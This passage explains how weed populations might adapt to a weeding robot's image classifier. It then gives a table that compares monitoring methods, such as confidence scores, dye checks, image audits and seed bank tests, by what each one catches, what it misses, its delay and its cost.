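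The effect should depend on the classifier's cue. A classifier that relied on leaf shape would favour weeds with crop-like leaves, and might eventually be unable to tell them from the crop. That would be a capability failure caused by a change in the weeds rather than the software. A machine that missed small plants would favour weeds that emerged late or grew slowly at first. Robot A's errors would let in-row weeds set seed, but their offspring would be no more likely to grow in a row, because a weed does not inherit its position. Auditing new images every year, with the results split by species, would give the best chance of noticing a change in the weeds early.

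### Comparing the monitors

The table includes both the signals the robot can produce by itself and the checks people make. The delays and costs are rough estimates.

| Monitor | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, uncertainty and size of label sets | Capability failures that make the classifier unsure | Confident errors, including most wrong cues | Seconds | Little computing, plus labelled images for calibration |
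| Disagreement among models | Hard images, or a wrong cue that only some models learned | Errors that all the models share | Seconds | Training and running several models |
| Distance from the training images | New species, soils or objects | Familiar plants in unusual positions | Seconds | Little computing |
| Error rate estimated without labels | Capability failures that lower the scores | Confident errors | End of the pass | Little computing |
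| Treatment rate | Sudden faults, such as a dirty lens or constant spraying | The wrong plants treated at a normal rate | End of the pass | Almost nothing |
| Hiding or editing a cue | Reliance on that cue, including goal misgeneralization | Cues that nobody thought to test | Hours | Extra computing and some checking by people |
| Dye | Escapes, including those from poor aim, and sprayed crop plants | Whether the model, threshold or aim was at fault | Same day | Dye and a walk through the field |
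| Random image audit | Common errors of both kinds | Rare errors, poor aim and hidden weeds | Days | About 300 labels |
| Audit of chosen conflict cases | A suspected wrong cue | Other wrong cues | Days | About 60 labels, plus the search |
| Scouting | Escapes and visible crop damage | Sprayed crop plants that survive, and usually the cause | 5 to 10 days, and again before harvest | Hours of walking |
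| Crop stand count | Crop plants that a blade, laser or non-selective herbicide killed | Escapes, sprayed crop plants that survive, and the cause | Days | Two counts of the same rows |
| Strip sprayed in full | Escapes due to the machine and not the herbicide | Whether the model, threshold or aim was at fault | 1 to 3 weeks | Extra herbicide |
| Untreated strip | Crop damage due to the treatment | Whether the model or the aim was at fault | Weeks, or until harvest | Lost yield and more weed seeds |
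| Seed bank test | Small escape rates that add up | The cause | Years, plus about 6 months in the greenhouse | Soil sampling and greenhouse work |
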